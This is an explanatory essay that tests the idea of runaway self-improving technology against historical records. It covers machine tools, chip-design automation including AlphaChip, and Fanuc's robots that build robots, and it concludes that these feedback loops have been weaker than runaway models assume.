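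The slope of an experience curve can change in practice. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of launch costs, finds a steeper curve for space launch since about 2010 and forecasts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from roughly $3,800 to $300 by 2040. This one case doesn't show that machines that learn would also steepen a curve, and the forecast still assumes that launching more payload makes launches cheaper.

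AI might also weaken the connection between output and cost. If AI could do the $1 million research project in the chemical example for $10,000, the project would be worth doing for a product that sells just over 10,000 kilograms. Companies could then improve thousands of products that they had never made in large quantities, and the costs of those products would fall with hardly any production experience. The cheaper research becomes, the less useful a curve from the era of human engineers would be for predicting how fast costs can fall.

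## Machine tools, the machines that make machines

The self-copying machine in the earlier equations is imaginary, but the closest real industrial equivalent is the machine tool. A machine tool is a power-driven machine, too large to hold in the hand, that cuts or shapes metal. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting edge to make round parts. A milling machine feeds the metal past a rotating cutter, and a grinding machine brings parts to an exact size. Machine tools are themselves made largely of such parts, so manufacturers use old machine tools to make new ones.

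According to Carlsson's *The Machine Tool Industry* (1983), engineers, mostly in England, developed the basic types of machine tools between about 1775 and 1830. Earlier machinery was mostly wooden. James Watt's steam engine needed a rounder cylinder than existing tools could produce, and would probably have been impractical without John Wilkinson's new boring machine. Carlsson's companion paper, *The Microeconomics of Organization and Productivity Change* (1983), describes how steam engines then gave ironmakers more power, iron became cheaper and more plentiful, and its wider use created more work for machine tools. This feedback began well over a century before the first computer chip or industrial robot, which makes machine tools the oldest industrial case of a technology that produces its own successors.

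### One solution, many customers

At first, manufacturers made their own machine tools. Specialist toolmakers emerged from the middle of the nineteenth century, and Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, studied how new methods spread through them. Rifles, sewing machines and bicycles have different uses, but their makers all have to turn, drill, mill and grind metal. Rosenberg called this growing similarity of methods across industries technological convergence. Once a toolmaker had solved a problem for one industry, it could sell the solution to others.

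A federal gun factory was forging parts in shaped dies by 1827, and sewing machine makers had taken up the method by 1856. In 1878 Albert Pope produced his first bicycle in a corner of a sewing machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. Bicycles needed ball bearings with perfectly round balls of equal size, which only grinding could produce. Lathes that toolmakers had developed for bicycle hubs later cut crankpins for locomotives. After 1900 carmakers became the largest customers, buying 25 to 30 percent of all machine tools.

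Each new industry gave toolmakers new problems, which fits Arrow's view that people stop learning when they only repeat old ones. Much of the pressure to improve machine tools therefore came from outside the loop. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, found that Rosenberg's account also works well for the parts of the computer industry whose main customers are technologists. The account fails in the commercial markets that have created most of the value, where technical advances must fit with commercial ones. If the same pattern holds for AI, improvements should spread easily within AI research, where technologists use the tools, and less easily from there to the rest of the economy.

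### Forty years of shipments

Almost no official statistics exist for the early industry, so McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, used company records. The fullest came from Brown and Sharpe, a former clockmaking firm in Providence, Rhode Island. It shipped its first machine tool in 1861, to a company with a government contract for muskets, but it earned more from sewing machines than from machine tools until 1885.

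| Period | Machine tools shipped by Brown and Sharpe | Sent to other toolmakers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1865–69 | 284 | 22 | 8% |
| 1870–74 | 507 | 16 | 3% |
| 1875–79 | 271 | 8 | 3% |
| 1880–84 | 1,010 | 63 | 6% |
| 1885–89 | 1,865 | 90 | 5% |
| 1890–94 | 2,529 | 194 | 8% |
| 1895–99 | 6,506 | 439 | 7% |
| 1900–04 | 9,305 | 649 | 7% |

Shipments grew 33-fold between the first period and the last, or about 10.5 percent a year. Growth rose from about 9 percent a year before the early 1880s to nearly 12 percent afterward. McDougall attributes this acceleration, which could be mistaken for the start of a runaway loop, to new industries such as bicycles, electrical equipment and cash registers, which began to buy light machine tools in large numbers. He saw no marked technical change in the company's products, which it also used in its own factory.

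Employment at American toolmakers also grew, from about 1,000 in 1860 to 29,000 in 1900, according to Thomson (2010) in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*. This rise was similar to that in Brown and Sharpe's shipments. Thomson also counted patents for metalworking lathes, the most common machine tool. They rose about sixfold between the decade around 1860 and 1900, but so did employment in the machinery industry as a whole. By this rough measure, the people who built machines did not become more inventive as their tools improved, although a patent count weights trivial and great inventions equally.

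The last column of the table shows the share of machine tools that went to other toolmakers, the most direct form of feedback. That share was no higher in the early 1900s than in the late 1860s. The true figure is uncertain, because nearly 40 percent of the machine tools went to dealers or to buyers McDougall could not identify. Of those with a known buyer, about 11 percent went to toolmakers. The records also leave out any machine tools that Brown and Sharpe kept for itself. Even so, only a small part of the industry's output was used to make more machine tools.

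### Learning in one factory

The economist Werner Hirsch published the best early measurements of learning in this industry in 1952. He studied seven new products and models from 1946 to 1950 at a large American company that had been a leading toolmaker for about 75 years. Five were machine tools, one was a textile machine, and one was a construction machine. The labor needed for each machine fell by 16.5 to 20.8 percent with every doubling of total output, close to the classic rate for airplanes.

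The average learning rate of 18.5 percent combined 25.6 percent for assembly with only 13 percent for machining, the cutting of the parts. After five doublings, 100 hours of assembly would shrink to about 23 hours and 100 hours of machining to about 50. Hirsch found little further saving in machining after the first twenty batches of five machines. Hirschmann's later figures for aircraft plants show the same contrast between work that people pace and work that machines pace.

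Machine tools do the machining in a toolmaking factory, so the feedback loop ran through the part of the work that improved more slowly. The fastest learning came from people fitting parts together by hand. But Hirsch's rates cover a single plant over a few years, so they may miss much of what a toolmaker gains by replacing its equipment with a better generation.

One of his comparisons is more favorable to the loop. After building more than fifteen batches of a semi-automatic lathe, the company introduced a greatly improved model in the same plant. The new lathe had a significantly higher learning rate than the old one in both assembly and machining. Experience with one generation seems to have helped people learn faster on the next, as a strengthening loop would require, but this is only one pair of lathes.

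### Why toolmakers fell behind

*Cyclical behavior of productivity in the machine tool industry*, a 1981 US Bureau of Labor Statistics study by Duke and Brand, found that toolmakers' output per hour rose by an average of 1.1 percent a year between 1958 and 1980, compared with 2.8 percent in manufacturing as a whole. If machine tools greatly sped up their own production, toolmakers' productivity should have grown faster than that of other manufacturers, not slower.

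The growth rate of output per hour depends somewhat on the years chosen. Comparing only 1958 and 1980 gives about 1.8 percent a year, but 1958 was a very poor year, and output per hour rebounded by 23 percent in 1959. From 1959 to 1980 it rose about 0.9 percent a year. It peaked in 1966 and had not returned to that level by 1980.

Part of the reason is that toolmakers could not use the mass production they made possible for others. Customers wanted many kinds of machine tool but few of each, so toolmakers made the parts in small batches, with much skilled labor. From 1958 to 1977, payroll was 58 percent of value added (sales minus the cost of purchased materials and parts) in metal-cutting machine tools, compared with 47 percent in all manufacturing.

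These figures allow a rough check against the rule that f + b must exceed 1 for growth to run away. If people supplied 58 percent of the inputs, machines supplied at most 42 percent. A borrowed learning rate of 20 percent makes b about 0.32, so the total is

0.42 + 0.32 = 0.74

With a fixed workforce, each doubling of the stock of machine tools would then take about 1.2 times as long as the one before. At Hirsch's average learning rate of 18.5 percent, the total falls slightly, to 0.72. For the loop to run away at a 20 percent learning rate, payroll would have had to be below 32 percent of value added.

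This illustrative calculation probably overstates the machines' contribution, because the other 42 percent of value added also had to cover profits, rent and buildings, and much of a toolmaker's equipment was not machine tools. Value added leaves out the work of suppliers, who may have used less labor. But even if the whole supply chain had matched the manufacturing average, the total would have been only 0.85.

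### Deep slumps and old equipment

Demand for machine tools rises and falls sharply, because companies can put off buying equipment when business is bad. American output of metal-cutting tools fell from $41.3 million in 1907 to $16.8 million in 1908, then reached $44.3 million by 1910, according to the trade association figures that McDougall reproduces. In the slump after 1966, output fell by almost half in five years. Toolmakers kept many of their skilled workers, who would have been hard to replace, so working hours fell by only a third and output per hour dropped by 21 percent.

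Toolmakers also invested little in their own factories. In 1977 makers of metal-cutting tools spent about half as much on plant and equipment per employee as the average manufacturer. Only 23 percent of the machine tools in their factories were less than ten years old in 1976–78, compared with 31 percent across metalworking. Toolmakers were therefore using older machine tools than their customers were, and a feedback loop cannot be strong if producers are slow to adopt their own improvements.

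Such delays are much less likely in software, where a developer can use a new model as soon as training ends. Small batches are also less of an obstacle, since copying a model costs almost nothing. These parts of the machine tool record are therefore a poor guide to AI research. The dependence on skilled labor is more relevant, because AI research would similarly depend on people for any task that AI cannot do.

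### Numerical control

The most important change in machine tools after the Second World War was numerical control, which steered the tools by coded instructions instead of by hand. A programmer worked out the movements needed to make a part and punched them onto a tape. The control unit read the tape and moved the tool or the metal. A feedback mechanism compared the distance traveled with the programmed distance, corrected any error, and stopped the tool at the end of the cut.

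Carlsson traces the idea of guiding machine tools by numbers to John Parsons, an engineer who had used a crude computer to calculate the shape of helicopter blades. In 1948 Parsons saw plans for an airplane whose wings had to be milled out of thick slabs of aluminum. The wings would be weak if too much metal was removed and too heavy if too little was. He interested the US Air Force in such machines, and research began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1949. By 1958 one machine could mill, bore and drill a part while changing its own cutting tools.

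Toolmakers adopted numerical control slowly, though it should have suited them especially well. A factory could switch to a different part by loading a new tape instead of building new guides and clamps, which made small batches cheaper. Toolmakers began using numerical control in their own factories in the mid-1950s, but Duke and Brand report that more than twenty years later it controlled only 2 percent of all American machine tools and nearly 4 percent of those in the toolmaking industry. Many toolmakers were small firms that could not afford the early systems, and the slumps of the 1970s delayed adoption further.

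Much of the eventual drop in the cost of numerical control came from the electronics industry. Transistors and later integrated circuits replaced electric relays, reducing the number of control components by up to 90 percent and the wiring by up to 80 percent. Toolmakers had not produced this improvement with their own machine tools, so their feedback loop stayed open on the research side as well. It relied on advances that another industry had made for its own reasons.

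Duke and Brand expected numerical control and other computer-based methods to spread faster among toolmakers, but they ruled out full automation. They thought toolmakers would be able to build unmanned factories for others but could not afford to run one themselves, because such a complex system would cost too much whenever it stood idle.

### Better tools, fewer sales

As machine tools improved, customers also needed fewer of them. Numerical control cut machining time by 35 to 50 percent in a study of more than 350 companies. Until 1900, cutting edges moved through metal at up to 25 feet a minute. High-speed steel raised the speed to an average of 90, tungsten carbide to 150, and diamond-tipped tools to several thousand. American industry had about as many machine tools in the late 1970s as in 1963, even though most metalworking industries were producing more.

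If a factory has 100 lathes and replaces them with lathes that work twice as fast, it needs only 50, unless it can sell more parts. The output of machine tools grew by 1.6 percent a year from 1958 to 1980, compared with 3.8 percent for manufacturing. Under Wright's law, slow growth in output means slow learning, so making the tools more productive slowed the accumulation of experience that would have made them cheaper. A feedback loop avoids this problem only if demand for what the technology produces grows faster than the technology's efficiency. For AI, that would depend on whether developers can always find profitable uses for more research.

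### Gains in other industries

Toolmakers' own productivity may miss much of the effect of machine tools. Carlsson argues that much of that effect came from letting other industries reorganize production, improve quality and make entirely new products. After Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, the time to assemble a car fell from a day and a half to an hour and a half, and the machine shops needed much faster tools to keep up. One new machine cut the time for a flywheel from eighteen minutes to about one. More recently, ITIF's *Mapping Industrial Strength* (2025) cites research by Leah Boustan and others linking the spread of computer-based numerical control to rising labor productivity in the industries most exposed to it.

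The 1.1 percent figure may well be too low, because statisticians cannot easily put a value on improvements in quality. The average machine tool had 11.9 horsepower in 1938, 23.4 in 1948 and 50 in 1958, and accuracy improved too.

The objection is right about the value of machine tools to the economy, but it is weaker support for a runaway loop. Gains in car factories made cars cheaper, but they sped up the next generation of machine tools only to the extent that they fed back into toolmaking or its research. Counting omitted quality improvements would raise the estimated rate of progress without making it accelerate. If the official figures were too low by a steady 2 percentage points a year, the true rate would have been about 3.1 percent, still with no tendency to rise. Progress would have accelerated only if the omission grew year after year, and nobody has shown that it did.

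### After 1980

Computers then became cheap enough for even small toolmakers to use, so the later record is a further test. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output per Worker for Manufacturing*, the index for American machine tool makers (2017 = 100) rose from 72.7 in 1987 to 108.6 in 2023, or about 1.1 percent a year. The match with Duke and Brand's number is partly a coincidence, since they measured output per hour, but there is still no sign of acceleration after decades of computer control. Output per worker also continued to swing, falling by 21 percent in 2009 and then rising by 16 and 20 percent in the next two years.

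Output per hour in machine tool manufacturing grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing*. It grew by about 1.7 percent a year in machinery manufacturing as a whole, but by only about 0.8 percent in machine shops, which use machine tools to make parts to order. Any large gains among machine tool users must therefore have appeared elsewhere. In the broader metalworking machinery industry, output per worker was 6 percent lower in 2025 than in 2017.

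All these figures are American, so they would not show faster progress in Japan, Germany or China. The American industry, meanwhile, was losing ground. ITIF reports that the United States was the largest producer in 1981, with output worth $5.1 billion, and that more than two thirds of its firms closed over the following years. By 2022 the country ranked fifth, at $5.9 billion, while China produced $27.1 billion.

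The changes in leadership are some evidence against a very strong feedback loop. Britain led in machine tools until the mid-nineteenth century, and the United States had overtaken it by the century's end. If owning the best machine tools had made it much easier to build the next generation, the early leaders should have pulled further ahead. But they also sold those tools to their rivals. Brown and Sharpe sent at least a tenth of its shipments abroad every year from 1865, and in some years more than half.

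## Semiconductors, and the computers that design them

Chip design is the closest precedent for AI that improves AI. A modern chip has billions of transistors, far too many to draw by hand, so engineers use software called electronic design automation for part of the design and checking. This software automates some of the thinking, whereas machine tools mostly helped with physical work. It also runs on chips, so each new generation of computers can do more of the work on the next.

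Progress was also far faster than in machine tools. Transistor counts followed Moore's law for more than four decades, but the doubling time stayed at about two years even though the software kept improving.

### Learning on the production line

Experience lowers the cost of making chips mainly by reducing the share that are defective. For a new chip, that share can start as high as 90 percent and later fall below 10 percent, which cuts the cost of a working chip to about a ninth. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measured the effect of experience on costs in seven generations of memory chips, using quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992.

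"Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry" (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found an average learning rate of 20 percent. At that rate, a ninefold reduction in unit cost takes about ten doublings of cumulative output. A company learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by a competitor, whether or not the competitor was in the same country.

Most of this experience did little to help with the next generation of chips. It lowered costs noticeably in only two of the seven cases that Irwin and Klenow tested, and seven companies successfully entered the market for 64K chips without having made the previous generation. Since a generation lasted only three to five years, factories repeatedly had to start again. Production experience therefore can't explain decades of steady progress. The apparent 38 percent learning rate that Lafond and colleagues found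 for memory chips probably includes the gains from designing new generations.

Even the 20 percent figure is uncertain for any single generation of chips. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a time trend, the average learning rate dropped only to 18 percent, but the rate for 1M chips fell to about 1 percent and the rate for 4M chips rose to 31 percent. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, finds weaker learning after accounting for companies making several products at once. Much of the learning was also deliberate. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, costs fell because engineers worked to reduce defects, not just because companies made more chips.

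### Eighteen times the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured the research behind Moore's law. It added up research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment manufacturers, then divided the total by the income of college-educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling at the same pace. The 2020 journal version reports the same increase.

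Each researcher contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one did in 1971. Research productivity fell by an average of 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

These figures also give an estimate of diminishing returns. For a technology to improve at a constant rate, research effort must grow β times as fast as the technology does. Doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year, so

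β = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2

Each doubling then takes 2^0.2 times as much research as the last, or about 15 percent more. Over the period's 21 or so doublings, these increases compound to a factor of roughly 18.

By this measure, chips were unusually easy to improve. The table compares them with other technologies that Bloom and colleagues studied.

| Technology | β | Research for each doubling compared with the last |
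|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 14 to 79 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |

The only lower value was a negative β for one of their two measures of cotton research. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies kept hiring more researchers, who soon reached harder problems. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make the hiring worthwhile.

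The estimate depends on which research counts. The narrowest measure of research across the whole industry rose 8-fold and the broadest 26-fold, which puts β between about 0.14 and 0.22. The estimate also assumes that Moore's law held throughout. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (Kahng, Lee and Li, 2016) reports that from 2007 the transistor density of leading processors rose only 1.6-fold per generation, although manufacturing technology would have allowed a doubling. If a generation still took two years and research effort grew as before, β would be about 0.29.

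### What design software took over

Chip engineers first describe in code what the chip should do and how data should move through it. Synthesis software turns this description into logic gates, small circuits that perform operations such as "and" and "or". Placement software decides where each gate goes, and routing software draws the wires between them. Other programs simulate the circuit, check that signals arrive on time, and prepare tests for the finished chip. Kahng and Koushanfar write in *Evolving EDA Beyond its E-Roots* (2015) that tools can now turn a description of a complex chip's functions into a detailed geometric layout.

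The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a shared plan by chip companies and researchers, describes how the work changed. The table is based on its 2009 design chapter, which gives the number of logic gates one designer could complete in a year.

| Year | Change in design work | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point: designers describe how data move between storage elements | 4,000 |
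| 1993 | Design teams run automatic placement and routing themselves | 5,550 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block of the chip from description to layout | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Teams reuse blocks of up to about 75,000 gates | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Teams reuse blocks of up to a million gates | 56,000 |
| 2001 | One linked set of tools covers synthesis through layout | 91,000 |
| 2003 | One linked set of tools covers checking | 125,000 |
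| 2005 | Engineers describe hardware and software together at a higher level | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Teams reuse blocks of more than a million gates | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Chips contain many identical processor cores | 1,200,000 |

Productivity rose 300-fold in 19 years, and much of the gain came from reusing designs rather than from software doing a designer's job. The three steps that let teams reuse earlier work account for a factor of about 18, and repeating identical cores doubled productivity again. The four steps that introduced new tools or a new level of description account for a factor of only about 5. The division is somewhat artificial, since good tools also make it easier to reuse a block.

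Design productivity rose 300-fold, but at Moore's pace the number of transistors on a chip would have grown more than 700-fold over the same 19 years. By the end of that period, companies therefore needed more than twice as many designers per chip as at the start, unless they left some available transistors unused. The ITRS called this shortfall the design productivity gap.

### How much the tools saved

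The roadmap's best-known figures are estimates of what chips would have cost to design without these changes. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001) gives the example of a handheld organizer chip with 3 million logic gates. At 91,000 gates per designer per year, designing it would take about 33 designer-years and cost about $15 million in salary, overhead and software licenses. At the 1990 level of productivity, it would take about 750 designer-years and cost roughly $342 million.

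The ITRS's 2011 design chapter gives a larger gap. Designing the hardware for a portable consumer chip cost an estimated $25.7 million, and would have cost $7.7 billion without the innovations of 1993 to 2009. Some accounts, such as Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost*, compare the $7.7 billion with $40 million, but that figure includes software development, while the $7.7 billion covers only hardware.

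Each estimate is the size of a chip divided by the number of gates a designer can complete. The 300-fold saving for 2011 therefore repeats the 300-fold rise in productivity in the table and is not independent evidence that design became cheaper. The productivity figures come from the consultancy Gartner/Dataquest, which estimated that a designer in 1999 could complete 56,000 gates. A Japanese working group put the figure at 360,000 gates of new logic, or 720,000 with reuse.

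Some of the recorded gains also look like old forecasts. In 2001 the ITRS predicted that an "intelligent testbench", a tool that automates checking, would raise productivity by 37.5 percent in 2003. The 2009 edition lists a gain of exactly 37.5 percent for 2003, but credits it to a different set of checking tools. It moves the intelligent testbench to 2011, again with a gain of 37.5 percent. The 60 percent gain forecast for 2005 also became part of the record under a new name.

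The working group that produced the model had an incentive to produce large estimates. Kahng, its American co-chair, explains in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) that revenue and research funding for design software had stagnated, and that the group wanted to quantify what the software was worth. He describes the cost model as an example of the group's advocacy. The comparison also assumes that companies would have designed the same chip at any price. Without the new tools, companies would have designed simpler chips rather than spend $7.7 billion on a portable consumer chip.

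Kahng and colleagues took a more direct approach, running the 2010 to 2015 versions of one leading placement and routing program on the same designs. With an older manufacturing technology, layouts from the 2010 version had 13 percent more wire and used 9 percent more power than those from the 2015 version. These gains are modest for five years of development, though the tests covered only a few small designs. With a newer technology, the 2010 and 2012 versions left more than 5,000 rule violations in one design and could not complete it. Much of the tools' progress was therefore needed just to keep chip design possible as transistors shrank.

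### Why progress did not speed up

Companies used better tools to design larger chips instead of finishing the same chips sooner. Under the 15-year targets in the 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the number of transistors a designer could complete in a year would rise almost 100-fold, but the time needed to design a new chip would fall only from 12 months to 9. In Yudkowsky's series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months, by comparison, each interval is half the previous one.

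Coordination also kept the industry on a common schedule. A new generation of chips can go into production only when its new materials, light sources, printing equipment, packaging and test machines are all ready. The roadmap existed partly so that the firms developing them could plan for the same date. A design program that arrived two years early could help with existing chips, but it could not get the next generation into production sooner.

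Checking chip designs grew harder more quickly than creating them did. A circuit with 10 on-off storage elements can be in 1,024 states, and one with 20 can be in more than a million. Engineers can't try every state of a large chip, so they choose tests that are likely to reveal mistakes. By 2001 microprocessor projects had twice as many engineers checking designs as creating them. In 2009 the ITRS group called checking "a bottleneck that has now reached crisis proportions".

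Software then became an even larger expense. By the group's 2009 estimates, the hardware for a portable consumer chip cost $15.7 million to design, and the accompanying software cost $29.6 million. If better tools had halved the hardware cost, the total would have fallen by only about 17 percent. The same weak-link effect limits growth in Jones and Tonetti's model.

Smaller transistors also meant that engineers could no longer ignore current leaking through a switched-off transistor, interference between neighboring wires, or slight differences between supposedly identical transistors. Design programs had to account for these effects just to keep working.

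Much of the progress also depended on physical machinery. Pillai (2013) found that improvements in microprocessors came largely from companies such as ASML, Nikon and Applied Materials, whose equipment lets chip makers print smaller transistors. Sales of design software were a little over 2 percent of chip sales, and companies invested far more in manufacturing processes than in design technology.

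Chip plants also became more expensive. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a new chip plant doubles about every four years. At that rate, a plant built 20 years later costs 32 times as much. Its chips would have about 1,000 times as many transistors, so the cost of each transistor could still fall, but fewer companies could afford to build the plant. In 2022 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned to spend $40 billion on its first two plants in Arizona. Better design software could make the chips from such a plant more valuable, but it did little to shorten the years of construction.

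### Signs of acceleration in longer records

Over a longer period, computing does seem to have accelerated. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. They could reject steady exponential growth in all six, but not growth in which each doubling took less time than the last.

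This is the strongest statistical evidence for compounding in the history of computing, but it doesn't show that computers caused the compounding. Most of the series begin long before anyone could use a computer to design another. Nordhaus described the long-run pattern differently in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones.

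A single increase in growth rate can look like continuous acceleration. Suppose a technology's performance doubles every ten years for half a century and then every two years for another half century. Its average doubling time since the start keeps falling throughout the second period, even though growth is steady before and after the change. The shift to electronics came from a new physical method. A similar shift could happen again, but the shift to electronics is weak evidence of how strongly one generation of chips speeds up the next.

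The number of people working on computers also grew, so the acceleration is not evidence of runaway growth. The acceleration also did not last everywhere. Pillai describes microprocessor progress between 1971 and 2008 as speeding up and then slowing down. Blok tracked the prices of computer parts on a personal website (*Trends in Computing*, 2011) and later noted that his data up to 2021 showed a "dramatic slowdown".

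### Why design automation did not cross the 20 percent threshold

In Davidson and colleagues' model, runaway growth is possible even if AI does only 20 percent of chip research. By 2001, software placed a chip's gates, drew its wires and checked much of the result, which sounds like far more than 20 percent. Either the threshold is wrong or design software did not count as automation in the model's sense.

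The model's share, f, measures how much total research increases when the supply of AI labor rises by 1 percent. This is different from the share of formerly manual work that machines now do. If software can place all the gates on a chip in one night, machines do all of that work, but doubling the software's speed saves only half a night in a project that takes a year.

In the model's simplest form, f also equals computing's share of research costs. The ITRS figures imply that software licenses made up about a third of the cost of employing and equipping a chip designer, but those fees also paid for the programmers who wrote the software. Design was only part of chip research, much of which was physical work on materials and equipment. If computing accounted for a tenth of design costs and design for a third of research, f would be about 3 percent.

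The measured β of 0.2 also already includes the help researchers got from computers. Bloom and colleagues converted research spending into the number of people it could hire. But computing became cheaper every year, so the money spent on it bought more and more research. Real research effort therefore grew faster than their measure of it, and each improvement in chips must have been harder to find.

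Suppose computers supplied a constant share h of chip research, and computing power per dollar grew at the same 35 percent a year as transistor counts. Research effort then grew by 6.8 + 35h percent a year, and

β = (6.8 + 35h) / 35 ≈ 0.2 + h

If computers supplied 10 percent of the research, the true β was 0.3 and the true threshold was 30 percent. If they supplied 30 percent, the threshold was 50 percent. On these assumptions, the old loop was 20 percentage points short of the threshold however much design software contributed. It needed a growing number of researchers to keep a steady pace, which a loop at the threshold would not have needed.

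The 20 percent threshold therefore applies to automation beyond what chip designers already had. The next table shows what further automation would do if the number of human researchers and total spending on chips stayed fixed. It assumes the first doubling still takes two years.

| Further share of chip research automated | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for all doublings |
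|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 times | unlimited |
| 20% | same | unlimited |
| 30% | 0.93 times | 30 years |
| 50% | 0.81 times | 11 years |
| 80% | 0.66 times | 6 years |

The history of design automation gives good reasons to doubt the times in the table, though it doesn't refute the threshold, because the industry may never have automated another 20 percent of its research in this sense. The times assume that every improvement immediately reaches all the computers doing the research, but companies take years to build factories and replace old chips. Like the threshold, they also leave out bottlenecks. Once placement and routing took little effort, checking, software and manufacturing made up more of the remaining work, so further gains in layout mattered less. An AI system that automated only the easiest 30 percent of chip research might create the same problem.

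### AI as a chip designer

Engineers hoped to use machine learning in chip design well before today's AI systems. Kahng and colleagues describe a US defense research program that aimed to cut the design time of complex chips from years to months. One proposal would have reduced design time from 130 weeks to 30, partly by training software to predict how the design tools would perform, so that engineers could choose good settings without repeated trial runs.

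The best-known AI system for chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which arranges a chip's large blocks, such as memories, before other software places the smaller parts. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) treats this task as a game in which the system places one block at a time and receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. The system improves by playing many times on different chips. The paper reports that it produced a layout in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers, who could take months.

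Google used AlphaChip for its tensor processing units, the chips on which it trains and runs AI models. The loop is unusually direct, since AI running on one generation of chips helps lay out the next. In 2024 Google reported that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks in one recent generation, with wires 3.2 percent shorter than in its engineers' layouts, and 25 blocks in a later generation, with wires 6.2 percent shorter. Wire length is only one of many things that determine how good a chip is.

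Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than older software. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested Google's public version and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, usually did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had used much less computing power.

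Google's objection is important because AlphaChip learns from earlier chips and can't show its main advantage without that training. But outsiders can't repeat the tests on Google's confidential designs, and Google's comparison with human engineers doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best conventional software. Google's continued use of the system is good evidence that it is practical, but how much it adds to existing tools remains uncertain.

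Later systems work on other parts of the design. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimized. Google planned to include the simplified circuit in a future AI chip. Goldie and Mirhoseini left to found Ricursive Intelligence, a company that aims to automate chip design and use the resulting chips to build better AI. It announced in January 2026 that it had raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation.

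Even fully automating chip design would leave much of the loop unchanged. Suppose a new chip takes 12 months to design and 4 to manufacture and test. If AI cut the design time to one month, each round would take 5 months instead of 16, but further speedups in design could save at most one more month. The gains would also be limited by what existing factories could print, unless AI sped up research on new manufacturing equipment too.

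## Industrial robots that build robots

Unlike chip design software, industrial robots do physical work. An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that can weld, paint, lift or assemble, depending on its program and the tool at its end. Robots are also made of parts that must be machined, painted and assembled, so a robot maker can use its own robots to build more. The Japanese company Fanuc has done this since 1981, long enough to show whether it makes costs fall in a self-reinforcing way.

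### The unmanned factory

As Freitas and Merkle (2004) recount in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Japan's industry ministry supported a study of unmanned manufacturing from 1973 to 1976. The study proposed a factory that would need a crew of 10 instead of about 750 workers and would eventually be capable of "self-reproduction". A seven-year research program followed, with a budget of about $57 million.

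In September 1980 Fanuc, already a leading maker of numerical controls for machine tools, announced a $38 million robot factory near Lake Yamanaka. The plant opened in January 1981. Robots controlled by small computers made other robots there, and the plant ran without attendants for one or two of its three daily shifts. Fanuc expected it to produce robots and electronic equipment worth $70 million in the first year with 100 supervisors. Within five years, Fanuc expected it to produce $300 million a year with 200 people, partly by using robots the plant had built. Annual output per person would have risen from $700,000 to $1.5 million.

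Some people at the time expected the same process to spread through all of industry, and called it "superautomation". Using robots to build robots would make them cheaper. Cheaper robots would be worth buying for more jobs, and the added demand would lead makers to automate further, which would lower costs again.

The first plant did not bear this out. Freitas and Merkle cite a report that it was an economic failure and eventually closed. Fanuc still pursued the idea. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) described a new factory in which large numbers of robots assembled motors. In April 1998 the company opened a successor to the robot plant, where a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots. The robot used a three-dimensional camera and six force sensors to correct for parts slightly out of place.

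### What Fanuc's robots do now

Fanuc's robots now work at nearly every stage of its production. According to Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories*, they cast, press and paint parts, and they tend machine tools that run unattended through nights and weekends. They do every step of making the amplifiers that power the motors, from mounting circuit boards to testing. Finished robots travel automatically to a test area, where they run continuously before inspection.

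People still do some of the assembly at Fanuc. They work alongside collaborative robots, which can safely share a workspace with people, to build spindles for drilling machines and handle the heavy parts of molding and wire-cutting machines. A 2017 Bloomberg profile, summarized in Slashdot's *The Factory Where Robots Build Robots*, reported that about 80 percent of the company's assembly work was automated. It described factories where robots made other robots in the dark and stopped only when storage space ran out.

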